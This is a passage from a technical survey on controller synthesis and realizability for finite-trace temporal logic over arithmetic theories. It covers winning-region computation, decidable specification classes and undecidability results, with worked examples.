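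The result is an AND-OR graph. At an AND-node the environment moves next, and the controller must be able to win along every outgoing edge. At an OR-node the controller moves next and needs only one edge along which it can win. Each edge is labeled with a formula, so that all values with the same consequence share an edge. De Giacomo and colleagues group values this way to reduce the number of branches for Boolean variables. The grouping is essential for numeric variables, because a separate edge for each value of x would make the graph infinite. De Giacomo and colleagues have the controller move first, whereas Winkler has the environment move first.

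For any given values, exactly one of the formulas on the edges leaving a node holds. Some of these formulas may be impossible to satisfy, such as x < 0 ∧ x > 5, because progression does not check arithmetic. The next step makes such edges harmless.

In the cloud example, no constraint contains the current y, so Alice has just one unconditional edge at every OR-node. Her choice of y matters only because the next day's constraints refer back to it, and the graph alone doesn't show this effect.

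### Configurations and the controllable preimage

The procedure therefore works with configurations, each consisting of an AND-node and the values that all variables had at the last step. There are infinitely many configurations, but we can describe a set of them by assigning one formula to each node. For example, the formula y > x + 2 at the node Bound set describes every configuration in which Alice has just chosen a bound more than 2 above the day's demand.

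Let C be such an assignment of formulas to nodes. Its controllable preimage means the same as before, except that it is now a set of configurations. Suppose an AND-node s has edges with conditions w₁, w₂ and so on. After the environment takes the edge wᵢ, the controller's edges have conditions cᵢⱼ and lead to the nodes sᵢⱼ. The preimage at s is then

∀X ⋀ᵢ (wᵢ → ⋁ⱼ ∃Y (cᵢⱼ ∧ C(sᵢⱼ))),

where X stands for all the environment's variables and Y for all the controller's. In words, whatever values the environment picks for X, they satisfy one of the conditions wᵢ, and the controller must then have values for Y that satisfy one of its own conditions and land in the target set. If no values satisfy some wᵢ, the implication for that edge is true automatically. If no values satisfy some cᵢⱼ, the controller cannot use that edge.

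The quantifiers bind the new values of x and y, so only x̄ and ȳ remain free. At node s, x̄ and ȳ are the values from the step just taken, so the last operation renames them to x and y.

The iteration then has the same two lines as for finitely many states. Win₀ is true at accepting nodes and false at all others, and

Winᵢ₊₁(s) = Winᵢ(s) ∨ Pre_Winᵢ(s).

So Winᵢ(s) describes the values with which the controller can win from s within i more steps. The start node has no earlier values, so the formula there has no free variables and is either true or false in linear arithmetic.

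### Eliminating the quantifiers

Each round adds another "for all X, there exists Y" to the formula. After ten rounds the formula has twenty alternating groups of quantifiers, and it is hard to tell whether the tenth round added anything. Quantifier elimination removes this nesting by replacing the formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. Over the rationals, for example, ∃y (a < y ∧ y < b) is equivalent to a < b. Over the integers it is equivalent to a + 1 < b, because an integer must fit between a and b. Integer arithmetic also needs constraints on remainders, since ∃y (x = 2y) means that x is even.

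The procedure has to decide whether quantified formulas are true and whether two of them are equivalent. Winkler's definitions do not strictly require quantifier elimination, but linear arithmetic over the rationals and over the integers both allow it, and existing solvers implement it.

### The cloud example worked out

Win₀ is true at Done and false at the other three nodes.

In the first round, consider Bound set. If the environment breaks a rule or the bound exceeds demand, the run goes to Done. Otherwise it goes to Missed, which isn't yet winning. Alice is therefore certain to win in one step exactly when no next demand leads to Missed:

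¬∃x (x ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ x̄ + 2 ∧ x ≥ ȳ).

A suitable x exists exactly when both lower bounds, 0 and ȳ, are at most the upper bound x̄ + 2. Eliminating x therefore gives

¬(0 ≤ x̄ + 2 ∧ ȳ ≤ x̄ + 2),

which is the same as ȳ > x̄ + 2 ∨ x̄ < −2. After renaming,

Win₁(Bound set) = y > x + 2 ∨ x < −2.

The first part is the useful one and covers the case where Alice has set the bound more than 2 above today's demand. The second part covers a demand so far below zero that the environment cannot obey both rules the next day. For instance, a demand of −3 may rise only to −1, which is still negative.

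The same calculation at Missed gives x < −2. (Winkler's Example 7 mistakenly has "false" here, but this does not affect the rest of the example.) At Start, a non-negative demand leads to Bound set, which was not winning in round 0, so Win₁(Start) is false.

In the second round, the formula at Start becomes

∀x (x ≥ 0 → ∃y (y > x + 2 ∨ x < −2)).

For every x there is a number larger than x + 2, so this is true. The formulas for the other nodes do not change, and a third round changes nothing.

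| Node | Win₀ | Win₁ | Win₂ and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | true |
| Bound set | false | y > x + 2 ∨ x < −2 | y > x + 2 ∨ x < −2 |
| Missed | false | x < −2 | x < −2 |
| Done | true | true | true |

The procedure has reached a fixed point only when the formulas at all nodes have stopped changing. The formula at Start is false in both round 0 and round 1, so a procedure that checked only that node would stop one round too early and wrongly reject the specification.

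Winkler's Example 8 reuses the formula for Bound set but wrongly prints its second part as x < 0. The correct condition is x < −2, as in Example 7. If x is −1 and y is 0, the printed formula counts this as winning, but the environment can set the next demand to 1. That demand breaks neither rule, because it is non-negative and exactly 2 higher than x, and it exceeds the bound of 0. The error doesn't affect actual runs, because a run reaches Bound set only after a demand of at least 0.

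### Reading off the strategy

The controller also uses the formulas to choose its outputs. At each step, it inserts the known values into the formulas for the nodes it can reach next, and uses a solver to find a value of y that makes one of them true.

Suppose demand on the first day is 3. The next node is Bound set, whose formula becomes y > 5 ∨ 3 < −2, so y must be greater than 5. Alice may choose 6, after which her second output does not matter. If demand on the second day is 4, as in Winkler's example, or 5, the bound exceeds it and the run is over. A demand of 6 or more would be a rise of at least 3, which violates the growth rule, so Alice would win anyway.

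In longer runs, the controller has to move at each step to a configuration that satisfies a formula from an earlier round. Otherwise it might stay among winning configurations forever without finishing. Suppose a controller must bring y to 0, changing it by at most 1 per step. It can win from both 3 and 4, so if it only avoided losing positions, it could alternate between them forever. If it has to move from a configuration in Win₃ to one in Win₂, then Win₁, then Win₀, it finishes in three steps.

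### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Winkler's Theorem 2 connects the formulas with strategies in three parts:

- (i) If Winₘ(Start) is satisfiable for some m, the strategy read off from the formulas realizes the specification within a bounded number of steps.
- (ii) If some strategy always finishes within m steps, Winₘ(Start) is satisfiable.
- (iii) If the disjunction of all the formulas Winᵢ(Start) is well defined but unsatisfiable, no strategy of bounded length exists.

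For linear arithmetic, "satisfiable" means "true" here, because the formulas at Start have no free variables. The distinction matters only for theories whose symbols have several possible interpretations.

The proof of part (i) is by induction on m. If a configuration satisfies Win₀, its node is accepting and the trace so far satisfies the specification. If it satisfies Winₘ but not Winₘ₋₁, it lies in the preimage of Winₘ₋₁. Whatever input the environment chooses, exactly one edge condition holds, and the preimage formula guarantees an output that leads to a configuration in Winₘ₋₁. By the induction hypothesis, the controller can finish from there within m − 1 steps.

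Part (ii) reverses the argument. If a strategy always finishes within m steps, its answer to any first input leads to a configuration from which it finishes within m − 1 further steps. By induction, that configuration satisfies Winₘ₋₁. Since this is true for every first input, the original configuration lies in the preimage of Winₘ₋₁ and hence in Winₘ. The argument also covers strategies that use the whole history to choose their outputs, because the node and the last values contain everything about the past that can affect the rest of the run.

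Part (iii) follows directly from part (ii), since a strategy of length m would have made Winₘ(Start) true.

Together, the first two parts make the iteration a semi-decision procedure for bounded realizability over any theory with decidable quantified formulas. The procedure computes the formulas round by round and answers yes as soon as the one at Start is true. If a strategy with at most m steps exists, it does so by round m. If there is no bounded strategy, the formulas may stop changing or keep changing forever.

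### A realizable specification with no bound

Part (iii) rules out only bounded strategies. In Winkler's Example 9, a strategy exists, but no fixed number of steps is enough. The environment first picks a non-negative number u and sets x to 0, then raises x by 1 at every step. The controller must copy u into y, keep y constant, and wait until x equals y.

The formula as printed needs two repairs. Its assumption about x uses the strong next operator, which requires a second step to exist. The controller could therefore end the run after one step, make the assumption false, and win without doing anything. The variables must also be integers, since otherwise the environment could choose u = 0.5, which x would never equal. With a weak next, and over the integers, the specification is

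(u ≥ 0 ∧ x = 0 ∧ X_w G(x = x̄ + 1)) → (y = u ∧ F(x = y) ∧ X_w G(y = ȳ)).

If u is 3, then x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the controller wins at the fourth step. In general it needs u + 1 steps. Every run ends, but the environment can make a run arbitrarily long by choosing a large enough u.

When x reaches y, what remains of the specification is that y must stay constant if there are further steps. This formula holds if the run stops there, but it is not literally "true", the label Winkler requires for an accepting node in the graph. De Giacomo and colleagues instead test whether the remaining formula holds on an empty trace, which handles this case correctly.

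Call the node where the controller is waiting Counting. If x follows its rule, the controller wins at the next step exactly when y is one more than x. The formulas at this node are

Win₁: y = x + 1

Win₂: y = x + 1 ∨ y = x + 2

Winᵢ: 1 ≤ y − x ≤ i.

Every round adds one more possible distance, so the iteration never stops. At Start, round i handles every u up to i − 1, but the environment can choose u = i. Winᵢ(Start) is therefore false for every i, and so is the disjunction over all i. The condition of part (iii) therefore holds, although the specification is realizable.

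A program that computed one round after another would never answer yes or no on this example, because no finite round makes Start true. A person can see that the formulas at Counting together cover every case with y > x. One more preimage step from this combined formula makes Start true, since the controller can set y to u whatever u is.

The procedure can give a stronger negative answer when the formulas at every node stop changing. If round K + 1 adds nothing at any node, the environment can keep any run that is outside Win_K from ever entering it. So if the start is outside Win_K, the specification is unrealizable, even by strategies of unbounded length. Theorem 2 does not include this result, but it follows from the argument used for finitely many states. The procedure therefore decides realizability for any class of specifications where the formulas always stop changing.

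### When the environment has finitely many moves

In Example 9 the environment has infinitely many choices for u. If the environment has only finitely many choices of input at every step, such as a set of Boolean signals or a whole number from 1 to 100, every realizable specification is boundedly realizable. This follows from König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, but is not a theorem in Winkler's paper.

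Every winning strategy satisfies the specification within a bounded number of steps. For a given strategy, the input histories after which the specification has not yet held form a tree, and each history has finitely many one-step continuations. If there were no bound on the length of the run, the tree would contain infinitely many histories. At least one branch from the root would then lead to infinitely many histories, as would at least one of the branches that follow it, and so on at every level. Following these branches would give an infinite sequence of inputs along which the specification never holds. But a winning strategy must satisfy the specification at some step for every infinite sequence of inputs, so the tree is finite and its depth gives the bound.

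The preimage formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that from some configuration, the controller can answer each of 100 possible inputs by reaching a configuration in some Winᵢ, where i may depend on the input. The largest of the 100 values of i works for all of them, so the next round adds the original configuration. With infinitely many inputs there may be no largest value, as at the start of Example 9.

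Winkler's procedure therefore confirms every realizable specification with finitely many inputs, as long as the theory is decidable. The controller's outputs can still range over all the integers. There may also be infinitely many inputs that immediately violate an assumption, because such an input ends the run and adds nothing to the tree.

This does not make realizability decidable. Realizability was undecidable even in the first reduction from counter machines, where the environment had no choices. The procedure must therefore run forever on some machines that never halt, although it stops on others, such as a machine in which no instruction leads to the halt instruction. König's lemma also does not give a way to compute the bound in advance. If it did, a program could compute the bound, check strategies up to that length, and decide whether any given counter machine halts.

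Faella and Parlato (2023) present a closely related result in *Reachability Games Modulo Theories with a Bounded Safety Player*. In their games, one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The preventing player, who corresponds to the environment, has at most k moves in any situation, while the other player may have infinitely many. They observe that, with this bound, a winning strategy for reaching the target forms a finite tree, and that a program can search for such a tree by increasing height if the underlying theory is decidable. They also prove that the question of who wins remains undecidable, again by a reduction from two-counter machines.

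The running example is a game between Cinderella and her stepmother, played with several buckets in a circle. In each round the stepmother pours one unit of water into the buckets, divided however she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows. She has infinitely many ways to divide the water, but with five buckets Cinderella has only five possible replies. If the stepmother has a winning strategy, it therefore always wins within some fixed number of rounds.

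### How hard the case of infinitely many inputs is

The previous section showed that realizability over the integers is not even semi-decidable once the environment can choose an arbitrary integer. Results about programs from the 1970s and 1980s show how much harder the problem becomes if the environment can choose such integers repeatedly.

*Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (Apt and Plotkin, 1986) studies programs with the command x := ?, which sets x to an arbitrary integer. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) credits Ashok Chandra, in 1978, and Apt and Plotkin with proving that deciding whether such a program halts whatever integers it receives is Π¹₁-complete. A problem is in the class Π¹₁ if it amounts to deciding whether every infinite sequence of integers has a finite beginning that passes some mechanical test. Here the sequence lists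 the values the program receives, and the test is whether the program has halted. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one.

The method used for counter machines also turns such a program into a specification. The controller must list the program's states in order, and whenever the program executes x := ?, the controller must copy the environment's current input. The controller has no freedom, so the specification is realizable exactly when the program halts for every choice of integers. Realizability with lookback over linear integer arithmetic is therefore at least as hard as any problem in Π¹₁.

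It is also no harder. The winning region is the smallest set of configurations that contains the accepting ones and its own controllable preimage. A classical theorem about such definitions places the region in Π¹₁ when formulas of integer arithmetic define the preimage. This classification, like the argument from König's lemma, is derived from known results.

Apt and Plotkin point out that a Π¹₁-complete problem is harder than determining which statements of ordinary arithmetic are true. An algorithm could not decide realizability in general even if it could look up whether any statement about addition and multiplication of natural numbers is true, including whether a given program halts on a given input.

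They also explain why the count of rounds has to go beyond the finite numbers. In Example 9, the start becomes winning one round after all the finite rounds. If the environment could choose a second number when the first wait ended, the computation would need a second infinite series of rounds. Ordinals can number these rounds because they continue the count past every finite number. Apt and Plotkin show that termination proofs for programs with x := ? need all the recursive ordinals, which are the ordinals that a program can describe as an ordering of the natural numbers.

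Requiring a fixed bound makes the problem much easier, since bounded realizability is semi-decidable. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana find a similar contrast for programs that combine coin tosses with choices made by an adversary. Deciding whether the expected running time is finite against every adversary is Π¹₁-complete. If a single bound must hold for all adversaries, the problem is still undecidable but at a much lower level, Σ⁰₂.

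### What remains open

Winkler asks whether the restriction to bounded realizability in Theorem 2 can be lifted. It cannot be lifted for linear integer arithmetic with unrestricted inputs, because realizability is not semi-decidable there. The restriction is unnecessary when the environment has finitely many inputs. Between these cases, methods could recognise patterns such as the one in Example 9, where the single formula y > x summarises infinitely many rounds. Such methods can succeed on many unbounded specifications, but not on all.

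Faella and Parlato leave open a related case, in which the player trying to reach the target has limited moves and the opponent is unrestricted. This would describe a controller with a few discrete settings that has to reach a goal despite continuous disturbances. König's lemma gives no bound here because the disturbances can take infinitely many values.

Winkler's paper does not include an implementation. Winkler plans to start with linear arithmetic and use existing solvers that can eliminate quantifiers. Winkler acknowledges that quantifiers are notoriously hard to handle, but points to recent verification tools that eliminate them successfully. Building the graph and the winning formulas together might also save work, because the tool could then stop before the graph is complete.

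Experiments with a related method suggest how this procedure might perform. *Strategy Synthesis for Linear Arithmetic Games* (Farzan and Kincaid, 2018) presents a method that, as Faella and Parlato describe it, solves versions of a game with longer and longer time limits. It stops when the player trying to reach the target wins one of them, or when it can extend the other player's strategy to the game without a limit. Faella and Parlato compared its implementation, SimSynth, with their own method, which translates the whole game into a system of logical clauses and passes it to a general-purpose solver. They used the Cinderella game with five buckets and limited running time to ten minutes.

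| Bucket capacity | Winner | SimSynth (seconds) | Faella and Parlato (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Stepmother | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | Stepmother | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | Stepmother | no answer | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | Cinderella | 162.0 | 8.0 |
| 3.0 | Cinderella | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 4.0 | Cinderella | 0.8 | 2.2 |

At a capacity of 1.8, the stepmother has a winning strategy of bounded length. SimSynth is complete for such strategies, so its search through longer and longer games must eventually find one, but it did not within ten minutes.

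## Kinds of specification for which realizability can be decided

Winkler's procedure gives a yes-or-no answer if the formulas at all nodes stop changing. Some restrictions on specifications guarantee this because only finitely many different formulas can appear. The winning sets never shrink, so some round must then add nothing. Winkler proves that the formulas stop changing for four classes of specification, and Bhaskar and Praveen prove decidability for a fifth by a different method.

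The classes don't cover every easy specification. Alice's cloud specification belongs to none of them because it limits how much x can grow from one day to the next. Even so, its formulas stopped changing after two rounds.

### No lookback

In the simplest class, no constraint mentions a previous value. One member is the pair of rules that separated integers from rationals earlier:

G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

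The first rule links two steps but compares each variable only with a constant, so it needs no lookback. The formula X(ȳ > x) is outside the class.

In *Realizability Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez and Sánchez decide realizability for this class by Boolean abstraction, which translates the specification into one with only Boolean variables. They work with infinite traces, so the controller has to satisfy the specification forever.

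The translation first replaces each constraint with a proposition. Writing a for x < 2, b for y > 1 and c for y < x gives

G((a → Xb) ∧ (¬a → c)).

If the controller could set b and c freely, it would win by always making both true. But the numbers may not allow this, so the translation also has to record which combinations of b and c the controller can still reach after each input:

| Numbers | Input | Both y > 1 and y < x | Only y > 1 | Only y < x | Neither |
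|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | x < 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integers | x = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Integers | x > 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rationals | x ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rationals | 1 < x < 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rationals | x ≥ 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each row becomes a Boolean input, and the environment must choose exactly one of them at every step. An extra formula then limits the controller to the combinations in that row. For the integer case x = 2, it is

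(x = 2) → ¬a ∧ ((b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c)),

where "x = 2" is now just the name of a Boolean input. Any synthesis tool for Boolean specifications can solve the result.

Over the integers, the environment wins by choosing x < 2 and then x = 2. The second step requires both b and c, and the table doesn't include that combination. Over the rationals, the controller can always choose y = 1.5, which makes b true at every step and c true whenever x ≥ 2.

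The integer example in *Realizability Modulo Theories* leaves out the case x > 2. The answer is still correct, because x = 2 gives the controller strictly fewer options than any larger x, so the environment never needs to choose a larger number.

To find the rows automatically, a program goes through every set of combinations and checks whether some input leaves the controller with exactly that set. Each check is a formula of the form "there is an x such that these combinations are possible for some y, and the others are impossible for every y". With n constraints there are 2^n combinations and 2^(2^n) sets, so three constraints require 256 checks, four require 65,536 and five require more than four billion. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore also describe how to verify a translation that a faster method has guessed.

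The method works for any theory in which such formulas are decidable, including linear arithmetic and real arithmetic with multiplication. One table is enough for the whole run because the options at each step depend only on the current input.

A Boolean strategy doesn't produce numbers, so Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1*, add two components that compute them while the controller runs. One finds the current input's case, and the other uses a solver to find an output that matches the combination the Boolean controller selects. For example, if the second rule requires y ≤ x instead of y < x, the specification is realizable over the integers. For the input x = 4, the Boolean controller may select "y > 1 and y ≤ x", and the solver may return y = 2.

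Winkler's Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for finite traces. Without lookback, the winning formulas have no free variables, so the formula at each node is either true or false. With N non-accepting nodes, at most N rounds can change any node's formula, as for Boolean specifications.

Winkler also uses the example above and calls it realizable over the rationals, but this is true only for infinite traces. On finite traces, the strong next requires another step whenever x < 2, so the environment can choose x = 0 forever and prevent the run from ever ending correctly. With a weak next, the controller can stop after one step and win even over the integers. The difference between the two kinds of number returns if the specification uses a weak next and also requires a second step:

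X(true) ∧ G((x < 2 → X_w(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

### Comparisons over the rationals

Winkler's Theorem 4 allows lookback but restricts the constraints to monotonicity constraints, which compare a variable with another variable or with a constant using =, ≠, < or ≤. The variables range over the rationals. An example is

(x > x̄) U (x = y ∧ y = 10),

which requires x to rise until x and y are both 10. Alice's specification is outside the class because x − x̄ ≤ 2 contains a subtraction. Winkler cites a specification for a magnetometer on NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft as a practical case that needs only such comparisons.

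The computation stops because eliminating quantifiers from comparisons over the rationals produces only comparisons among the remaining variables and the same constants. Suppose the specification has two variables, x and y, and one constant, 0. These three values can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties. Each winning formula describes a set of these orders, and the computation ends when a round adds no order at any node. With N nodes, at most 13N rounds can add an order.

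Over the integers, elimination can also produce conditions on gaps, such as x + 1 < y. If each further round requires another integer between x and y, the formula becomes x + 2 < y, then x + 3 < y, and so on, with no limit to the number of different formulas.

Bhaskar and Praveen express this difference as the completion property. A set of numbers with its relations has this property if, for every satisfiable set of constraints, any values that satisfy the constraints among some of the variables can be extended to values for all the variables that satisfy the whole set. The integers lack this property, as the constraints x < y, x < z and z < y show. The values x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy the first constraint, but no integer z satisfies the other two. Over the rationals, z = 0.5 satisfies both.

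Their Theorem 10 shows that realizability over infinite traces is 2EXPTIME-complete whenever the completion property holds, the same complexity as for Boolean specifications. The proof uses a finite game in which each player chooses only the positions of new values relative to recent ones, instead of choosing numbers. The completion property guarantees that a player can always find numbers that fit the chosen positions.

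### Equality and remainders over the integers

The completion property also holds for the integers if constraints can test only whether two values are equal, since there is always another integer that differs from all those used so far. Winkler's Theorem 5 covers a somewhat larger class, integer periodicity constraints. These may

- test whether two variables are equal;
- compare a variable with a constant;
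- compare remainders, as in y ≡₇ ȳ + 1.

The last constraint means that y and ȳ + 1 have the same remainder when divided by 7, so it could require a controller to move to the next day of the week at each step. The constraint y > ȳ is outside the class because it compares the sizes of two variables.

Suppose all constants in a specification lie between 0 and 10 and all remainders are for division by 7. The constraints can then distinguish only 25 kinds of integer: the 11 numbers from 0 to 10, seven remainders for larger numbers and seven for negative ones. The only other thing they can test is which variables are equal. A winning formula therefore describes a set of finitely many possible situations. Each kind outside the range from 0 to 10 contains infinitely many integers, so a player can always find a new value of that kind.

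This argument fails if the constraints can also compare two large integers by size. The distance between the integers would then matter, because it determines how many other values fit between them.

### Dependency chains of limited length

Winkler's Theorem 6 allows addition as well as lookback, but it limits how far constraints can connect values across time. Suppose a shop's daily order y must exceed the previous day's demand x by at least 3, and the shop must eventually place an order of at most 10:

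X_w G(y ≥ x̄ + 3) ∧ XF(y ≤ 10).

The computation graph has a separate node for each variable at each step, and an edge between two nodes if a constraint contains both values. For four steps of this specification it looks like this:

```
x₁     x₂     x₃     x₄
   \      \      \
y₁     y₂     y₃     y₄
```

No path has more than one edge, however long the run. A specification has K-bounded lookback if every path without repeated nodes has at most K edges in any run, so here K is 1. Equalities between variables don't count as edges, because the graph merges two variables that must be equal into one node.

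Now suppose an order must also be at most twice the same day's demand, y ≤ 2x. This adds an edge between x and y at every step, which connects all the short pieces into one path y₁, x₁, y₂, x₂, y₃, …. The path grows with the run, so the specification doesn't have K-bounded lookback for any K.

For the original specification, after the first day, the shop can finish on the next day if and only if some order is at least x + 3 and at most 10, which means x ≤ 7. The second round gives the same formula, because the shop can't prevent the next demand from being greater than 7, so the procedure stops. The environment can keep demand above 7 forever, so the specification is unrealizable.

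In general, a past value that no path connects to the current values cannot affect what the controller should do now. The procedure can separate out the part of the formula about such values, and that part is either true or false. The rest of the formula has a bounded number of nested quantifiers and uses finitely many constraints, so there are only finitely many possibilities for it up to equivalence. The theory must be decidable for formulas with that many nested quantifiers, as linear arithmetic is over both the integers and the rationals.

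Constraints that fail must also count as edges. Winkler gives (x = y) U (x > x̄ ∧ X(x > x̄)) as an example of 3-bounded lookback, but it does not fit the definition. Before x rises, the run can follow a loop in the AND-OR graph whose condition includes x ≤ x̄. Repeating this loop connects x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on in a path of unlimited length.

### Why the classes for satisfiability are larger

The example would qualify if we counted only the constraints that the formula requires to be true. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) defines bounded lookback this way for satisfiability. Its search for a satisfying trace uses history constraints, which are formulas that describe what the steps so far imply about the current values. A specification has finite memory if only finitely many different history constraints can occur, in which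 case the search always ends.

In the earlier example of an endless search, x stays below 0 while y keeps rising from 1, so the history constraint after each step is x < 0 ∧ y > 1. The search can abandon the branch when this formula recurs with the same remaining obligations, because the steps in between have made no progress.

Geatti and colleagues prove finite memory for all the classes above and for some larger ones. One of the larger classes contains every formula whose only temporal operators are F, X and X_w, whatever arithmetic its constraints use. Another restricts only the constraints that have to hold repeatedly, such as those on the left side of an "until". For example, a formula in this class can require x and y to rise until x + y > 10, even though x + y > 10 is not a simple comparison.

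Neither of these larger classes makes realizability decidable. To see this, take the two-counter machine from the first reduction, but let the environment own the instruction number q and both counters. The controller wins if the environment starts wrongly, breaks one of the machine's rules or reaches the halt instruction:

¬(q = 1 ∧ c₁ = 2 ∧ c₂ = 0) ∨ XF(¬Rules) ∨ F(q = 4).

The specification uses only the temporal operators X and F. A satisfying trace is easy to find, since the environment can start with q = 2. But the specification is realizable if and only if the machine halts, because otherwise the environment can follow the rules forever. The same construction works for every two-counter machine, so realizability is undecidable for this class.

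The constraint inside F has to hold only once in a satisfying trace. To win, however, the environment must keep it false at every step, which can connect values across the whole run. The negated constraints therefore cause problems for deciding realizability, though not for deciding satisfiability.

### Single-sided games over the integers

Bhaskar and Praveen restore decidability for integer comparisons by letting constraints compare the environment's variables only within a step. They call such variables future-blind, and call variables that constraints may compare across steps look-ahead. A game is single-sided if all the environment's variables are future-blind. Realizability for single-sided games is 2EXPTIME-complete over infinite traces (Theorem 20).

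For example, suppose a cloud system allocates y units of resources. The environment requests a new virtual machine by making two inputs, r₁ and r₂, equal, and y must then rise at the next step. Writing Xy for the next value of y, the specification is

G(r₁ = r₂ → y < Xy).

If the environment sets the number of virtual machines, a rule that y must rise whenever that number rises is outside the class, because the rule compares an input with its own earlier value.

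The grammar also requires each constraint to contain either only future-blind variables or only look-ahead variables, so a constraint can't compare an input with any output that the specification also compares across steps. For instance, a specification in this class can't require an output y never to fall and also to stay below a limit x that the environment sets. Inputs can affect such outputs only through yes-or-no conditions such as r₁ = r₂. The grammar has no constants or addition.

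Without the ban on mixed constraints, a specification could require the controller to copy every input into an output, and could then compare these copies across steps. This has the same effect as comparing the inputs, so the reduction that uses only integer comparisons would apply again and realizability would be undecidable. Allowing addition would also make the problem undecidable, because the first reduction uses only the controller's own past outputs.

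Under these restrictions, the environment has only finitely many moves that matter. Within a step, only the order of its values and the size of the gaps between them can affect the controller. The gaps matter because the controller may have to fit its own future-blind variables into them. For example, with four future-blind variables in total, a gap larger than 3 is no more useful than a gap of 3. For the controller's look-ahead variables, only the order of their recent values matters. The game therefore has finitely many situations.

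A strategy that chooses orders must still be turned into one that chooses integers, and on infinite traces this can fail. For example, if y must fall at every step but stay above a fixed z, every finite part of the run is possible, but the whole run is not, because only finitely many integers lie between z and the first value of y. Bhaskar and Praveen represent strategies as trees and use automata to reject those that need infinitely many values in a finite gap.

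This problem doesn't arise on finite traces. The environment has finitely many relevant moves, so by König's lemma every winning strategy has a fixed bound on its length. The controller can therefore leave large enough gaps from the start.

Bhaskar and Praveen also extend the theorem to specifications that require some event to happen within a fixed but unspecified number of steps. This doesn't change the complexity.

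### Typical constraints on a controller's outputs

An AI controller often has to respect limits that depend on its own earlier outputs. None of these papers classifies such limits, but their theorems and a few short arguments settle five common kinds. A kind counts as decidable if an algorithm can decide realizability for every specification that uses such limits across steps, possibly for several outputs, and keeps its other constraints within the class named in the table. Realizability may be harder to decide for a specification that combines several kinds than for one that uses a single kind.

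The constraint y ≠ ȳ forbids repeated actions. It only tests equality, so it is a periodicity constraint over the integers and a monotonicity constraint over the rationals.

The constraint y ≥ ȳ, which requires that an output never be lower than its previous value, is a monotonicity constraint, so realizability is decidable over the rationals. Over the integers, it is decidable for single-sided games. If the specification can also compare these outputs with inputs, realizability is undecidable by the copying argument.

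If an integer output can change by at most 2 per step, its remainders on division by 5 before and after a step determine the exact change. A specification can therefore force a change of exactly 1 by prescribing the next remainder. This lets the output act as a counter, and two such outputs can simulate a two-counter machine. Over the rationals, a specification can also force a change of exactly 1 if it can require a minimum change as well as a maximum.

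**Total spending under a budget.** Let s be the total so far, so that s = s̄ + y and s ≤ B. If each amount spent is a non-negative integer and B is fixed, the total can take only B + 1 values, so realizability is decidable. If refunds are possible, the remaining budget can grow without limit and act as a counter, which makes realizability undecidable.

With rational amounts, realizability is undecidable even without refunds. A controller halves its remaining budget when it spends exactly as much as it leaves unspent. Two budgets that start at 1 can therefore represent a counter, whose value is the number of times the controller has halved the first budget minus the number of times it has halved the second. Halving the first adds 1 to the counter, and halving the second subtracts 1. The counter is 0 exactly when the total spent from each budget is the same. Four budgets can thus simulate a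 two-counter machine without the total spent from any budget exceeding 1.

**No return within k steps.** The controller can store its last k outputs in extra variables, with h₁ = ȳ, h₂ = h̄₁ and so on, and y must differ from all of them. These constraints again use only equality tests. k must be fixed because a specification has a fixed number of variables.

Bounding the integer values makes all five kinds decidable. If y is between 0 and 100, the rule y ≤ ȳ + 2 becomes 101 rules of the form "if y = v now, then y ≤ v + 2 at the next step", and none of them needs lookback. The single-step constraints may then use any linear arithmetic. The bounds must apply to every variable that the specification compares across steps, including inputs. A wide range can make the automaton very large.

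Over the rationals, a capped variable can still take infinitely many values, as the budget example shows. A cap does help with limits on change if every constraint compares a variable, or the difference between two variables, with an integer constant. Eliminating quantifiers then produces only constraints of the same kind, and only finitely many of these matter under the cap.

| Constraint on outputs | Integers without a cap | Rationals without a cap | Effect of a cap |
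|---|---|---|---|
| No repeated action | Decidable (periodicity constraints) | Decidable (monotonicity constraints) | Integers: other constraints may use any single-step linear arithmetic |
| Never lower than before | Decidable in single-sided games; undecidable if comparisons with inputs are possible | Decidable (monotonicity constraints) | Integers: always decidable |
| Change of at most 2 per step | Undecidable | Undecidable if a minimum change is also possible | Integers: decidable. Rationals: decidable if all constraints compare values or differences with integers |
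| Total spending under a fixed budget | Decidable without refunds, because the budget is itself a cap; undecidable with refunds | Undecidable, even without refunds | Integers: decidable if the total also has a lower limit. Rationals: still undecidable |
| No return within k steps | Decidable for fixed k (periodicity constraints) | Decidable for fixed k (monotonicity constraints) | Integers: other constraints may use any single-step linear arithmetic |

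## Synthesis methods that are correct when they answer but may not answer

A limit such as "change by at most 2 per step" can take a specification outside every decidable class, but tools still solve many such specifications. The tools' answers are correct, but on some inputs the tools run out of time or memory before answering. Some tools speed up the backward computation, and others translate the numbers into propositions and correct the translation as they go. One can also search only for controllers with limited memory, or have a language model write a controller and then verify it. These approaches differ in what a "no" answer proves and in what, if anything, one can learn from a timeout.

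Most of the tools below handle infinite traces. Those that work backward do so by repeatedly solving the simpler problem of forcing the run into a target set. For LTLf, this problem is the whole task, because the controller only has to reach an accepting node once.

### Jumping to the limit of the backward computation

Suppose a controller must empty a queue of y jobs and can remove one job per step. The backward computation starts with y ≤ 0 and adds one more length in each round, so it never finishes if the queue can start at any length. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) presents GenSys-LTL, a tool that performs this kind of backward computation for general LTL games, and states that the tool does not terminate on some specifications.

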